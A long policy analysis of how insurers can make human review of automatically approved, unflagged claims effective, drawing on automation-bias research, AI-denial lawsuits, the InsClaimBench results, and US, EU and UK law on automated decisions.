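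On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the schedule both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Neither court has yet decided how much the doctors reviewed.

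### Judging before seeing the result

An insurer can ask the reviewer to record her own view of a claim before it shows her the model's output. Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the tool afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no longer over the task. Answering first made them more independent of the tool but no better at recognising when it was right.

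*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI recommendation, such as asking for their own decision first or making them wait. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the recommendation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an insurer that chooses its review screens by staff satisfaction may well choose ones that do less to prevent over-reliance.

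Both studies concern a visible recommendation. With unflagged claims, the insurer also has to hide the absence of a flag from the reviewer. Leaving the score blank will not do that, so the insurer has to mix in flagged claims, as in the random samples described earlier.

Mixing flagged claims with unflagged ones also makes fraud less rare in the queue. In the 100,000-claim example, 30 per cent of flagged claims and 0.83 per cent of unflagged ones are fraudulent. If one claim in five in the queue is flagged, about one in 15 is fraudulent, compared with one in 120 among unflagged claims alone. A reviewer who finds something every day or two has more reason to keep looking. But at that ratio, the 4,000 flagged claims can be mixed with only 16,000 of the 96,000 unflagged ones, so the method suits reviewing a sample of unflagged claims, not all of them.

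Hiding the score from a reviewer has a drawback, because a good score is evidence. Without it, she may question an honest customer whose odd-looking claim the model had good reason to pass. Showing her the score after she has recorded her view avoids most of this problem. The insurer should keep both her first answer and her final one. If she drops her suspicion every time she sees a low score, her independent judgement is recorded but doesn't affect the payment.

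### What people can see in a photo

Judging first helps only if the reviewer has useful evidence in the file, and photos are becoming less useful as evidence. Milliman's *Accidents that never happened* (2025) tested whether people could recognise AI-manipulated photos of damaged cars. They were right 50 per cent of the time, and experienced professionals did no better than chance.

Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, described the test in an interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers. It was a quiz in which each participant marked twenty images of damage, such as a flat tyre, hail dents or a broken bumper, as real or fake. He said the average score was 46 per cent and that neither age nor experience made a significant difference. Neither Milliman's summary nor the interview gives the number of participants, so the difference between 46 per cent and the 50 per cent expected from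 guessing may be due to chance. Milliman has a commercial interest in the problem because it advises insurers on this kind of fraud, but other researchers have found similar results.

| Study | Participants | Images | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliman | not given | car damage | 46–50% |
| Pavão | 165 | difficult general images | 54% |
| Roca and colleagues | over 12,500 | general images | 62% |

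In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately used hard cases, and participants averaged 7.3 seconds per answer. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues collected about 287,000 answers from an online game. Players have less at stake than an adjuster, but they expect to see fakes.

If half the images in a test are fake, a score of 50 per cent means that people call real photos fake as often as they call fake photos fake. An adjuster's suspicion would then be no evidence that a photo is fake. She might still stop some fraudulent claims, but only as many as she would by picking the same number of claims at random.

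Even 62 per cent accuracy is of little use where fraud is rare. Suppose an adjuster correctly identifies 62 per cent of fake photos and 62 per cent of real ones, and that every fraud the model missed involves a fake photo. If she looked at the photos on all the unflagged claims, she would question about 36,000 honest customers. The claims she questioned would have a 1.35 per cent chance of being fraudulent, up from 0.83 per cent for all unflagged claims.

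These figures apply to a person who sees only the finished image. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the US law firm Debevoise, suggests asking for the original image files and for photos taken from several angles and distances with a reference object in them. Van der Laan suggests a video, or an app that makes the customer take the photo live. Each of these gives the fraudster more to get right. For example, someone who has faked one picture of a dented door would have to produce several that agree with one another. Original files also contain data about when and how the photo was taken, although Milliman warns that fraudsters can easily get round checks on such data.

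People and software may also miss different fakes. Van der Laan describes an image of a broken wing mirror whose reflection showed the mirror intact, a mismatch that a person might spot more easily than software would. He thinks the two work better together than either does alone, but Milliman's published results do not include a test of the combination.

Reviewers need more time to examine more evidence, and an insurer could measure how much time is worth paying for. Kellogg Insight describes an image experiment in which researchers randomly gave participants one, five, ten or twenty seconds per image, or as long as they liked. An insurer could plant fraudulent claims and randomly give some reviewers two minutes per claim and others twenty. If the reviewers with more time caught no more fraud, they would probably need different evidence instead of more time.

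### What experts can do with a full file

Reviewers do much better at deciding what a policy covers. *InsClaimBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, compares six language models with four claims experts on car, property and health insurance claims. A language model wrote the files for the 3,780 synthetic cases from rules that experts and models had extracted from policies and laws, and fixed formulas produced the correct answers. Cases within a family share most of their facts but differ in one or more details, to test whether a model changes its answer when it should.

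| | Six models | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judging single rules | 87–95% | 94% |
| What happened and what caused it | 70–76% | 98% |
| Whether to pay | 74–80% | 97% |

The models' scores ranged from 48 to 73 per cent when an answer had to get both the decision and the amount right. The experts calculated 96 per cent of amounts correctly.

On these figures, the best model makes the wrong payment decision on 20 claims in 100, and an expert does so on 3. Even if all 3 of the expert's mistakes were among those 20, she would correct the other 17, provided she judged the claims herself.

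The comparison probably makes the experts look better than they are. They judged only about a tenth of the case families, while the models judged all of them. They also had the relevant rules in front of them, whereas the models had only the claim file when deciding whether to pay. The researchers used the experts mainly to check that the benchmark's answers were sound, so publishing it depended to some extent on high agreement. The claims are also tidy text files without the gaps and contradictions of real ones, and nobody had to inspect a photo or phone a garage.

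The experts also had time to consider each case. Each judged roughly 190 cases, and the researchers paid them the equivalent of 35 days' regular wages. That suggests five or six cases a day if each expert worked 35 days, or about 20 if the four shared the 35 days. The work included thousands of separate judgements about single rules. An adjuster who closes 40 files a day works much faster, and her accuracy could be much lower than 97 per cent.

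*InsClaimBench* is good evidence that experts can find errors in current models' coverage decisions. But it did not test experts who see a model's answer before deciding, as happens in most claims departments, so it does not show how many errors they would find at work.

### Authority to stop a payment

A reviewer who notices a problem must also be able to act on it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes an extreme case in which staff could not. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, used a model called nH Predict to estimate how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. According to the newsletter, which campaigns against insurers' denials, internal documents show a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the model's prediction, and staff who missed it risked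 discipline.

On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Examining every patient carefully would hardly change the result. UnitedHealth is defending a lawsuit over the tool. The case concerns limits on care rather than unflagged claims, but an adjuster whose manager expects her to release 98 per cent of unflagged claims the same day is in much the same position.

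ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Scoring reviewers by the number of cases they close rewards those who disagree least. Their results on planted test cases would be a better measure. The insurer should also make holding a claim as easy as paying it, for example with a button that delays payment for a day and lets the adjuster explain later.

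An adjuster's authority also needs limits, because someone who can stop any payment can delay honest customers on a hunch. If a second person had to confirm each hold within a day, most customers would lose little time.

### Written reasons for approving

Insurers usually have to explain a refusal, but they normally give no reason for an approval. The explanation for a refusal gives the customer something to dispute. Van Terheyden could see the flaw in the second doctor's reason because he knew he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test.

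*InsClaimBench* offers an argument for recording reasons when a claim is approved. In 48 to 67 per cent of all cases, depending on the model, the final decision was right but the model made at least one mistake about the rules behind it. Someone who checked only the decisions would miss these mistakes. The same mistake could cause a wrong payment on a later claim if the decision depended on it.

A reason is useful only if the reviewer had to examine the claim to write it. A reviewer could write "No concerns" on any file, but "The garage confirmed by phone that it replaced the door on 3 May" is specific to the claim, and another person can check it. Cigna says its denial letters gave specific reasons, including the coverage policy it had applied, but software can fill in such a reason for fifty claims at once.

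Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results in experiments. It made no significant difference to the professional pilots in the simulator study described earlier. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Neither experiment tested written reasons for approving an insurance claim. Writing one specific sentence might take a minute, so 96,000 claims would take 1,600 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. Insurers would do better to require written reasons only on claims they have chosen for a real review.

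### Value limits

A rule that sends every large claim to a person is much less useful if fraudsters learn the threshold, and they may already be staying under it. Claims Journal (2024) reports a survey of 200 UK claims handlers, of whom 93 per cent believed that scammers were concentrating on claims of £501 to £1,000. This is the handlers' impression, and it may come from seeing more small claims than large ones.

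An insurer can make the limit harder to exploit by drawing a new one at random for each claim. If every limit between $1,000 and $5,000 is equally likely, a claim for $4,900 has a 97.5 per cent chance of review and a claim for $2,000 has a 25 per cent chance. A garage can still lower its chance of review by asking for less, but it can no longer ask for a large amount just under the limit and be sure of avoiding review. However, reviewers get many more claims than with a fixed limit of $5,000.

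The insurer can also apply the limit to running totals. Ten invoices for $900 from one garage in a month would then count as $9,000, and a person would review them together. That person would be more likely to find a problem than someone reviewing a single invoice, because they could see whether the same dented door appeared in more than one photo.

### Showing what the model did not check

If the model never examined the photos, a missing flag can mislead the reviewer about where to look. A more useful screen would list what the system had and had not checked, for example that it read the invoice, did not examine the photos, and had two months of history on the customer. The insurer can show the reviewer this list before she forms a view, because it directs her attention without revealing whether the model flagged the claim. It can show her the score and the threshold after she has answered.

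In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested the effect of showing people a model's confidence. The confidence figures helped people trust the model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not. But this did not improve their decisions, and the researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks. An adjuster who learns that a score is unreliable can't do much about it if she has no other evidence.

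Such warnings also lose their effect if they appear on every claim. If the system never examines photos, for example, adjusters will soon stop reading "photos not examined". The insurer should then either have someone look at the photos on a set share of claims or openly accept that nobody does.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green doubts that better design can make this kind of control work. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviews suggests that people mostly can't. They accept wrong advice, override correct advice, and are poor at telling the two apart.

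Green argues that such policies can then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm fails, people blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public should be able to review that justification before the system goes into use.

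Some later work accepts much of his diagnosis but is less pessimistic. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. By ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors had the power to refuse a denial but had not seen the facts. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that people serve other purposes besides correcting errors, such as treating customers with dignity or taking responsibility. Those purposes are a good reason to have a person explain a refused claim, but a weak reason to have one click through approvals that no customer will ask about.

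*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either.

That result supports Green's argument for some insurance tasks but not others. Experts were much better than the models at deciding coverage in *InsClaimBench*, so expert review of those decisions has a fair chance of helping. People did no better than chance on photos of damaged cars, so requiring a person to look at every photo would mostly produce the false reassurance Green describes. A policy that requires only "a human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between the two tasks.

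Green wrote about governments, and public approval has no obvious counterpart inside a private insurer, but his demand for evidence transfers easily. An insurer could refuse to count any human step as a fraud control until it has used planted cases to measure how much fraud the step catches. Some steps would fail that test, and the insurer could drop or redesign them. Dropping a step in which people only click "approve" would remove the impression that somebody had checked, but little else.

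### A quick look at everything or a proper review of a few

In the example of 100,000 claims, the model passes 96,000, of which 800 are fraudulent. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, the insurer could pay $96,000 for them to glance at every unflagged file for one minute. Or it could pay $120 each for proper two-hour reviews, in which a reviewer examines the original photo files, phones the garage and recalculates the payment. Assume that proper reviews establish fraud in 60 per cent of the fraudulent claims they cover.

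A glance can only raise a suspicion, which someone then has to follow up with a proper review. Suppose reviewers who glance at the files question 5 per cent of the frauds and 1 per cent of the honest claims. Following up the resulting 992 claims costs about another $119,000 and stops 24 frauds. The glances and follow-ups together cost $215,000, which would pay for 1,792 proper reviews without any glancing.

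| Scheme | Cost | Honest claims properly reviewed | Frauds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at all, reviewers notice something | $215,000 | 952 | 24 |
| Glance at all, reviewers no better than chance | $211,000 | 952 | 5 |
| Proper review of 1,792 chosen claims | $215,000 | 1,702 | 54 |
| Proper review of 1,792 random claims | $215,000 | 1,777 | 9 |

If the reviewers' suspicions are no better than chance, they question 1 per cent of frauds and 1 per cent of honest claims. The glance then amounts to picking 960 claims at random, which the insurer could have done for free with a spreadsheet. The $96,000 it spent only makes it look as if a person checked every claim.

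The third row assumes that 5 per cent of the chosen claims are fraudulent. The insurer might choose claims just under the threshold or claims where the model lacked important data. Proper reviews do better than the more successful glance if at least 2.2 per cent of the chosen claims are fraudulent, which is about 2.7 times the average for unflagged claims. A model that ranks claims reasonably well should let the insurer reach that rate. If it doesn't, the result is close to the last row, where one-minute glances do better, provided that reviewers really do notice something in that time.

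These results depend on the invented detection rates, and different rates could reverse the comparison. If reviewers who only glanced at claims caught 15 per cent of frauds and still questioned only 1 per cent of honest claims, they would stop 72 frauds for about $224,000. Some old-fashioned frauds, such as an invoice with another customer's name on it, may be that easy to spot. But software can often do the checks that a person can do reliably in a minute.

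Proper reviews also put more honest customers through an examination, about 1,700 instead of 950. Reviewers can reduce that burden by finishing the paperwork before they contact anyone.

Neither approach comes close to finding all the missed fraud. Catching the 54 frauds raises the combined capture rate from 60 to just under 63 per cent, and 746 still get through. The chosen reviews cover their cost only if each fraud stopped saves at least $4,000, compared with almost $9,000 for the glance, so the insurer should favour larger claims when choosing what to review. It should also set aside perhaps 300 of the 1,792 reviews for a random sample, although it would then catch seven or eight fewer frauds than the 54.

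## When the law requires a person to decide

An insurer that pays every unflagged claim without a human review will seldom break a law that requires one. Most such laws apply only to decisions against the customer, such as a denial, a reduced payment or a higher price. The law normally allows software to approve a claim or an application in full without a person's involvement.

Lawmakers had understandable reasons for this. The recent US laws followed reports of health insurers using software to refuse care, as in the Cigna case. A patient whose treatment is approved also has little reason to want the insurer to review the decision. The approach works less well when an approval harms someone later. A driver's claim may be approved for $600 too little, or a life insurer may rescind a policy that no underwriter read before it was issued.

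### Five health insurance laws

Most of the new laws deal with utilisation review, in which a health insurer checks whether a treatment is medically necessary. In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI in these decisions, according to Mondaq, and more states followed in 2026. The table compares five of the 2026 laws, using Mondaq's summary for Indiana and the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) for the others. A clinical peer is roughly a health professional qualified in the same field as the one requesting the treatment.

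| Law | Decision that needs a person | Who reviews | What the review requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia SB 444, from January 2027 | Any adverse determination | A review agent or organisation, with a clinical peer taking part | Software must not supersede the peer's judgement |
| Iowa HF 2635, from July 2026 | Denying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | AI must not be the sole basis |
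| Utah SB 319, from January 2027 | Refusing advance permission on medical grounds | The person who makes the decision | Independent medical judgement |
| Indiana HB 1271, passed March 2026 | Downcoding a claim on grounds of medical necessity | An employee or contractor | Reading the patient's medical record first |
| Washington SB 5395, from June 2026 | Denying advance permission on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or other health professional | Reviewing the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |

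Downcoding means paying for a cheaper service than the one billed. In all five states, the insurer needs a person to decide only if it wants to refuse or reduce something. Iowa expressly allows software to do the initial review of a request. Washington will require insurers to report the percentage of their denials that involved help from AI. The National Law Review describes no matching report on approvals, so the state's regulator may not learn how many approvals a person saw.

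One provision of Indiana's law covers ordinary claims, even those the insurer will pay without question. It prohibits doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit a claim unless someone involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it. The review could catch an accidental duplicate, but it is unlikely to stop a clinic that overcharges on purpose, because the clinic reviews its own bill.

These laws also leave out many patients, because state insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

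### How independent the reviewer has to be

Suppose software recommends a denial, and a doctor reads the recommendation and agrees after ten seconds. Whether the insurer has complied with the law depends on the state.

Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would have required a "qualified human professional" to review each determination before it became final, so it probably would have covered approvals as well as denials. According to Mondaq, however, it would not have required the reviewer to use independent judgement or stopped them from relying on the software's output. An insurer could have complied by having one employee click through a whole day's approvals. The National Law Review still listed the bill as pending on 2 July 2026, but it has almost certainly lapsed, because Oklahoma's regular session has to end in May and this was the legislature's last before the November elections.

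Iowa's requirement is somewhat stricter, since AI cannot be the only basis for a denial. But a "sole basis" rule may be easy to satisfy. If the doctor also glances at the diagnosis code, the insurer can argue that its decision had two bases, even if the software had already used that code.

An earlier version of the Georgia General Assembly's bill used similar wording, prohibiting AI from being the "sole basis" of an adverse determination. The final text of *S. B. 444* instead prohibits software from issuing an adverse determination until a person or review organisation has conducted a review in which a clinical peer participates. It became law as Act 411 on 5 May 2026, according to BillTrack50. An insurer therefore cannot send a denial first and involve a clinical peer afterwards. It is less clear how much a clinical peer must do to "participate".

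Utah has the most direct requirement. The person who refuses a treatment must exercise independent medical judgement and must not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. That presumably covers recommendations from colleagues as well as software, which is sensible because both can mislead a reviewer. But a regulator would struggle to prove what a doctor was thinking during a ten-second review.

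Washington's law is easier to enforce because it lists what the reviewer has to read. A regulator can check whether the reviewer opened the patient's history and for how long. The required reading also gives the reviewer evidence that the software may not have used. Indiana also requires someone to read the medical record, but Mondaq's summary mentions no medical qualification for that person.

None of the five appears to require reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's result, although doing so made radiologists less likely to follow an AI tool. According to the Louisiana Legislature, a state bill, SB 246, would have banned AI from any later review of a denial in which AI had played a part. It would also have let the patient obtain copies of the documents about the system. The state senate withdrew the bill on 28 May 2026.

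### Laws and bills that might cover approvals

Alabama's SB 63, which the legislature passed in April 2026, may be an exception to the general pattern. Mondaq quotes it as requiring that determinations "always be made by a licensed physician or other healthcare professional", who must weigh any AI recommendation against the patient's circumstances. The quoted words are not limited to denials, so unless the rest of the statute narrows them, a health insurer in Alabama could not approve a treatment by software alone. I am cautious about this reading because a ban on automatic approvals would delay care and do little to protect patients, which is the law's purpose.

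Pennsylvania's bills distinguish more carefully between approvals and denials. A healthcare provider would have to review the patient's records and document the assessment before any determination. The provider would also have to exercise judgement independent of the AI, but only for an adverse determination, such as a denial. The House version has been tabled (set aside without a vote) since May 2026.

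Outside health insurance, the closest attempt to require a human decision was Florida's House Bill 527, which would have allowed AI in claims handling only as an assistive tool. According to Mondaq, it would have prohibited insurers from basing a decision to pay or deny a claim, medical or not, solely on AI. For car and home insurers, this would have ended straight-through payment wherever the system used AI, although fixed rules without machine learning might still have been allowed. The bill died in the Rules Committee in March 2026.

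Other states may return to the question. California's insurance department is running a survey on AI and plans a public workshop for 15 December 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*. The department is asking about insurance generally and has not yet proposed a rule.

The federal government may also challenge state laws. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that states adopted 280 AI measures of all kinds in 2026, despite a December 2025 presidential order calling for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The Justice Department set up a task force for that purpose in January. State insurance regulators object to having their work overridden, relying partly on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, the federal law that leaves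 insurance regulation to the states.

### When an approval is partly a refusal

A law on adverse decisions has to define them, and many unflagged claims are borderline cases. Iowa's rule covers a downgrade as well as a denial, and Indiana's covers a payment for a cheaper service. If a car insurer accepts a claim but values the car $1,500 too low, the owner is harmed in much the same way as a patient whose insurer downcodes the bill. But the car insurer's system will record the claim as paid, and none of these health laws applies to it.

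Laws that require a person to review denials can also increase the number of approvals that nobody reviews. Suppose a doctor's review costs an insurer $60, and the software estimates a 60 per cent chance that a $50 blood test is unnecessary. Refusing the test costs almost nothing if software can do it alone. Once the law requires a doctor, the review saves $30 on average and costs $60, so the insurer will approve the test automatically. The patient is better off, and the insurer spends less than it would with a review, but no person examines a claim that the software rated as doubtful. The health insurers in the NAIC's 2025 survey were already far more willing to automate approvals than denials, and these laws give them another reason to do so.

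### Duties that cover every claim

Most US states have adopted some version of the NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices. McGuireWoods, a law firm writing for policyholders, quotes three of its provisions. One makes it an unfair practice to refuse payment "without conducting a reasonable investigation based upon all available information", so it protects only customers whose claims the insurer refuses. The other two apply whether or not the insurer refuses the claim. They require insurers to respond reasonably promptly to messages about claims, and to adopt and implement reasonable standards for promptly investigating and settling claims.

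Whether straight-through payment meets a reasonable standard probably depends on the claims. For a $250 claim for spoiled food, an insurer can argue that an investigation would cost more than it saved and that its duty includes paying promptly. Its case would be stronger if it had reviewed a random sample of unflagged claims and could say how often such payments were wrong, because an insurer that has never checked these claims has no evidence that its standard works.

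The model law also requires insurers to try in good faith to reach a fair settlement once it is reasonably clear that they owe money. That helps a driver whose payment is too low, whether or not a model flagged her claim. But the law targets conduct that is flagrant, or frequent enough to be a general business practice. Using the same wrong price for a car door in 10,000 claims might qualify, though a single such error would not.

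State anti-fraud rules come closer to requiring someone to look. California requires insurers to maintain a special investigative unit (SIU), and its regulations also require claims handlers, underwriters and call-centre workers to identify suspected fraud in their regular work and refer it to the SIU. The insurer must train them and give them written procedures that include a list of warning signs.

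These regulations assume that staff handle the claim. If a chatbot takes the report and software pays the claim, no claims handler can notice a warning sign. The insurer could argue that its fraud model checks for the same signs, which is a fair argument for a late report or a recent policy change but a weak one for an odd remark on the phone. The rules also don't require anyone to investigate a claim that nobody suspects, so an insurer can comply and still pay a fraudulent claim.

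The NAIC's model bulletin on AI covers AI throughout an insurer's business, including claims payment and fraud detection. Roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme of controls and take account of how far people are involved in the final decision. It does not require a person to review any particular case. It again focuses mainly on adverse outcomes, which it defines as decisions that harm a consumer in breach of insurance law.

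The NAIC maintains in a March 2026 issue brief, quoted in Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, that an insurer must follow the same state insurance laws whether a person, a model or an outside supplier makes the decision. Under this position, the insurer is responsible for an unflagged claim but has no additional duty to have a person review it.

The law can require checks before an approval, as it does for long-term care insurance, which pays for help with daily living. Under the NAIC's model regulation, an insurer must obtain medical evidence, such as a doctor's statement or a physical examination, before covering someone aged 80 or over. If an applicant lists a medicine that the insurer should have known was for a particular illness, the insurer cannot rescind the policy because of that illness. Regulators wrote these rules to stop post-claims underwriting, long before AI was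 a concern. A similar limit on rescission would suit accelerated life insurance, because it would give insurers a reason to read the prescription histories they have already bought.

### What examiners ask about the human step

The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement should help regulators see more clearly how insurers involve people in decisions. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the supplement is a set of questions examiners can use when they review a company, not a certification or a new law.

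Version 7.0 was due for a vote at the NAIC's meeting on 14–17 November 2026. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), dated the day after the meeting ended, still describes adoption as planned, so the result is unconfirmed.

Under that draft, regulators would consider whether a reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, whether overrides happen and are recorded, and what experience and qualifications the reviewer has. The insurer should be able to show that the review works, for instance with the share of decisions that reviewers override or escalate. Examiners can ask for documents to support the answers instead of accepting management's description.

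Insurers may find such documents hard to produce. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August that the most consistent answer he hears about AI governance is that a human is in the loop, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). He hears most of this in conversation and has not seen much written documentation. He thinks an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. For a system that assists people with important decisions, he would also ask whether reviewers have enough information, time and authority to question its output.

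Override rates are a poor measure of how well people review unflagged claims, because very few of those claims are fraudulent. In the earlier example, careful reviewers who stopped 30 per cent of the missed frauds and no honest claims would override the system on 240 of 96,000 claims, or 0.25 per cent. Reviewers who stopped 1 per cent of claims at random would have four times that override rate but catch only about 8 frauds. An examiner would learn more from the results of planted test cases.

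If software pays a claim without a reviewer, questions about the reviewer's authority do not apply, but the Supplement can still cover the model. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of changes to an earlier draft, separates models with a direct consumer impact from those with a material financial impact. A fraud model that misses thousands of small frauds could belong in the second group even if no customer complains. The staff also explain that regulators look first at inherent risk, the risk before any controls. An insurer should not be able to make a model look low-risk just by saying that a person checks its output.

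Version 7.0 may leave a gap, however. It lets regulators exclude simpler statistical models, rule-based systems and fixed formulas from the Supplement, on the reasoning that rate filings already provide enough oversight. Rate filings cover how an insurer sets its prices, and would not normally describe the rules that send a claim to the SIU or let it through. Many insurers still use such rules to flag fraud, so a regulator who applied the exclusion broadly could miss the system that determines which claims no one reviews.

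Imsirovic thinks the hardest systems to govern are those that route and pay claims or make underwriting decisions by themselves. He would expect them to have limits on what they can do, logs of their actions and a way to reverse mistakes. Reversing a payment is difficult once the customer has spent the money, so for claims the limits matter more.

### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), starts from a broader rule than the US health laws. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, whether favorable or unfavorable, if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A life insurance policy creates legal rights and duties, so both an automatic offer and an automatic refusal could fall under the article.

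The exceptions let an insurer automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer ask for a human, give their side and contest the result. Decisions that use health data need either explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. This stricter rule also covers approvals, so a life insurer must follow it even when an application raises no flag.

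The right to ask for a human review does little for unflagged cases because the customer has to use it. A driver who suspects an underpayment can ask for a review, but a driver who doesn't know about the missing $600 will not. Someone who was paid for a forged invoice will not ask either.

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act is probably the clearest legal statement that approvals don't need a human decision-maker. It lets an insurer automate decisions on benefits under an insurance contract if the insurer grants what the customer asked for. When an insurer pays an honest claim in full, the customer therefore has no right under Article 22 to object that software made the decision.

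A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when an employee is involved. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The employee must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. By that standard, decisions on a batch of unflagged claims are still automated if an employee approves the claims without opening them.

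In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

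The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would not have to explain it since it would not count as having made a decision.

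The same reasoning could apply to an insurer that buys fraud scores from another company. If its staff nearly always refuse or delay claims with a high score, the supplier may be making the decision in the legal sense. A low score is less certain to count as a decision when staff nearly always pay. Staff draw just as strongly on it, but the case concerned a refusal, and a customer who has been paid in full is unlikely to sue. The person most likely to test the question would be someone whose claim passed automatically and who later discovered an underpayment.

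When the insurer runs its own model, the gap that worried the court is smaller, because the same company calculates the score and makes the decision. The question is then whether an employee had any real part in that decision.

### The AI Act treats pricing and fraud differently

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and it classes AI as high-risk when it is used to assess risk or set prices for individual people in life and health insurance. The Act's high-risk list does not include car or home insurance, or decisions about whether to pay a claim. The list's entry for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and the Act's introduction also treats fraud detection in financial services as not high-risk where EU law provides for it.

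An unflagged life application and an unflagged car claim therefore fall under different rules. A model that lets a life applicant skip a blood test will normally be high-risk, while a model that misses a forged garage invoice will not. Some systems are harder to classify. A model that estimates whether an applicant has lied about smoking, for example, detects a kind of fraud, but the insurer uses it to assess risk and set the price, which suggests that the stricter rules apply.

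Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which causes many omission errors. Article 26 adds that the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

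The Act does not require staff to read every application. The amount of oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so a life insurer could plausibly issue policies automatically while staff monitor results and review a sample. Telling staff about automation bias will probably not be enough, since the students in the flight simulator missed events even though they knew their aid could fail. The Act's right to an explanation also belongs to people who consider that a decision has harmed them.

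These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including life and health pricing.

Claims handling and most other insurance uses fall under existing insurance law instead. In August 2025, EIOPA published an opinion on how national supervisors should apply that law to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The opinion creates no new duties. EIOPA expects controls in proportion to the risk, covering matters such as data quality, record-keeping, fairness and human oversight. An insurer would have to justify how it oversees a claims model, but could do so without assigning a person to each claim.

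The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now make significant decisions by computer alone in more circumstances, provided they tell customers and let them challenge the result with a person. Decisions that use health data remain more restricted. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so an employee's name on an approval does not by itself prove that a person was meaningfully involved. The change makes little practical difference to an ordinary car claim that software pays in full.

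### Whether approvals should need a person

Insurers' strongest objection to a wider requirement is delay. Requiring ten minutes of human review for each of the 96,000 unflagged claims would take 16,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time employees. If a hailstorm brought another 50,000 claims, mostly unflagged, those ten people would need six months to review them, even if they did nothing else. California gives an insurer 40 days to accept or deny a claim once it has the customer's proof. Nearly all the customers waiting would be honest, and some would need urgent roof repairs.

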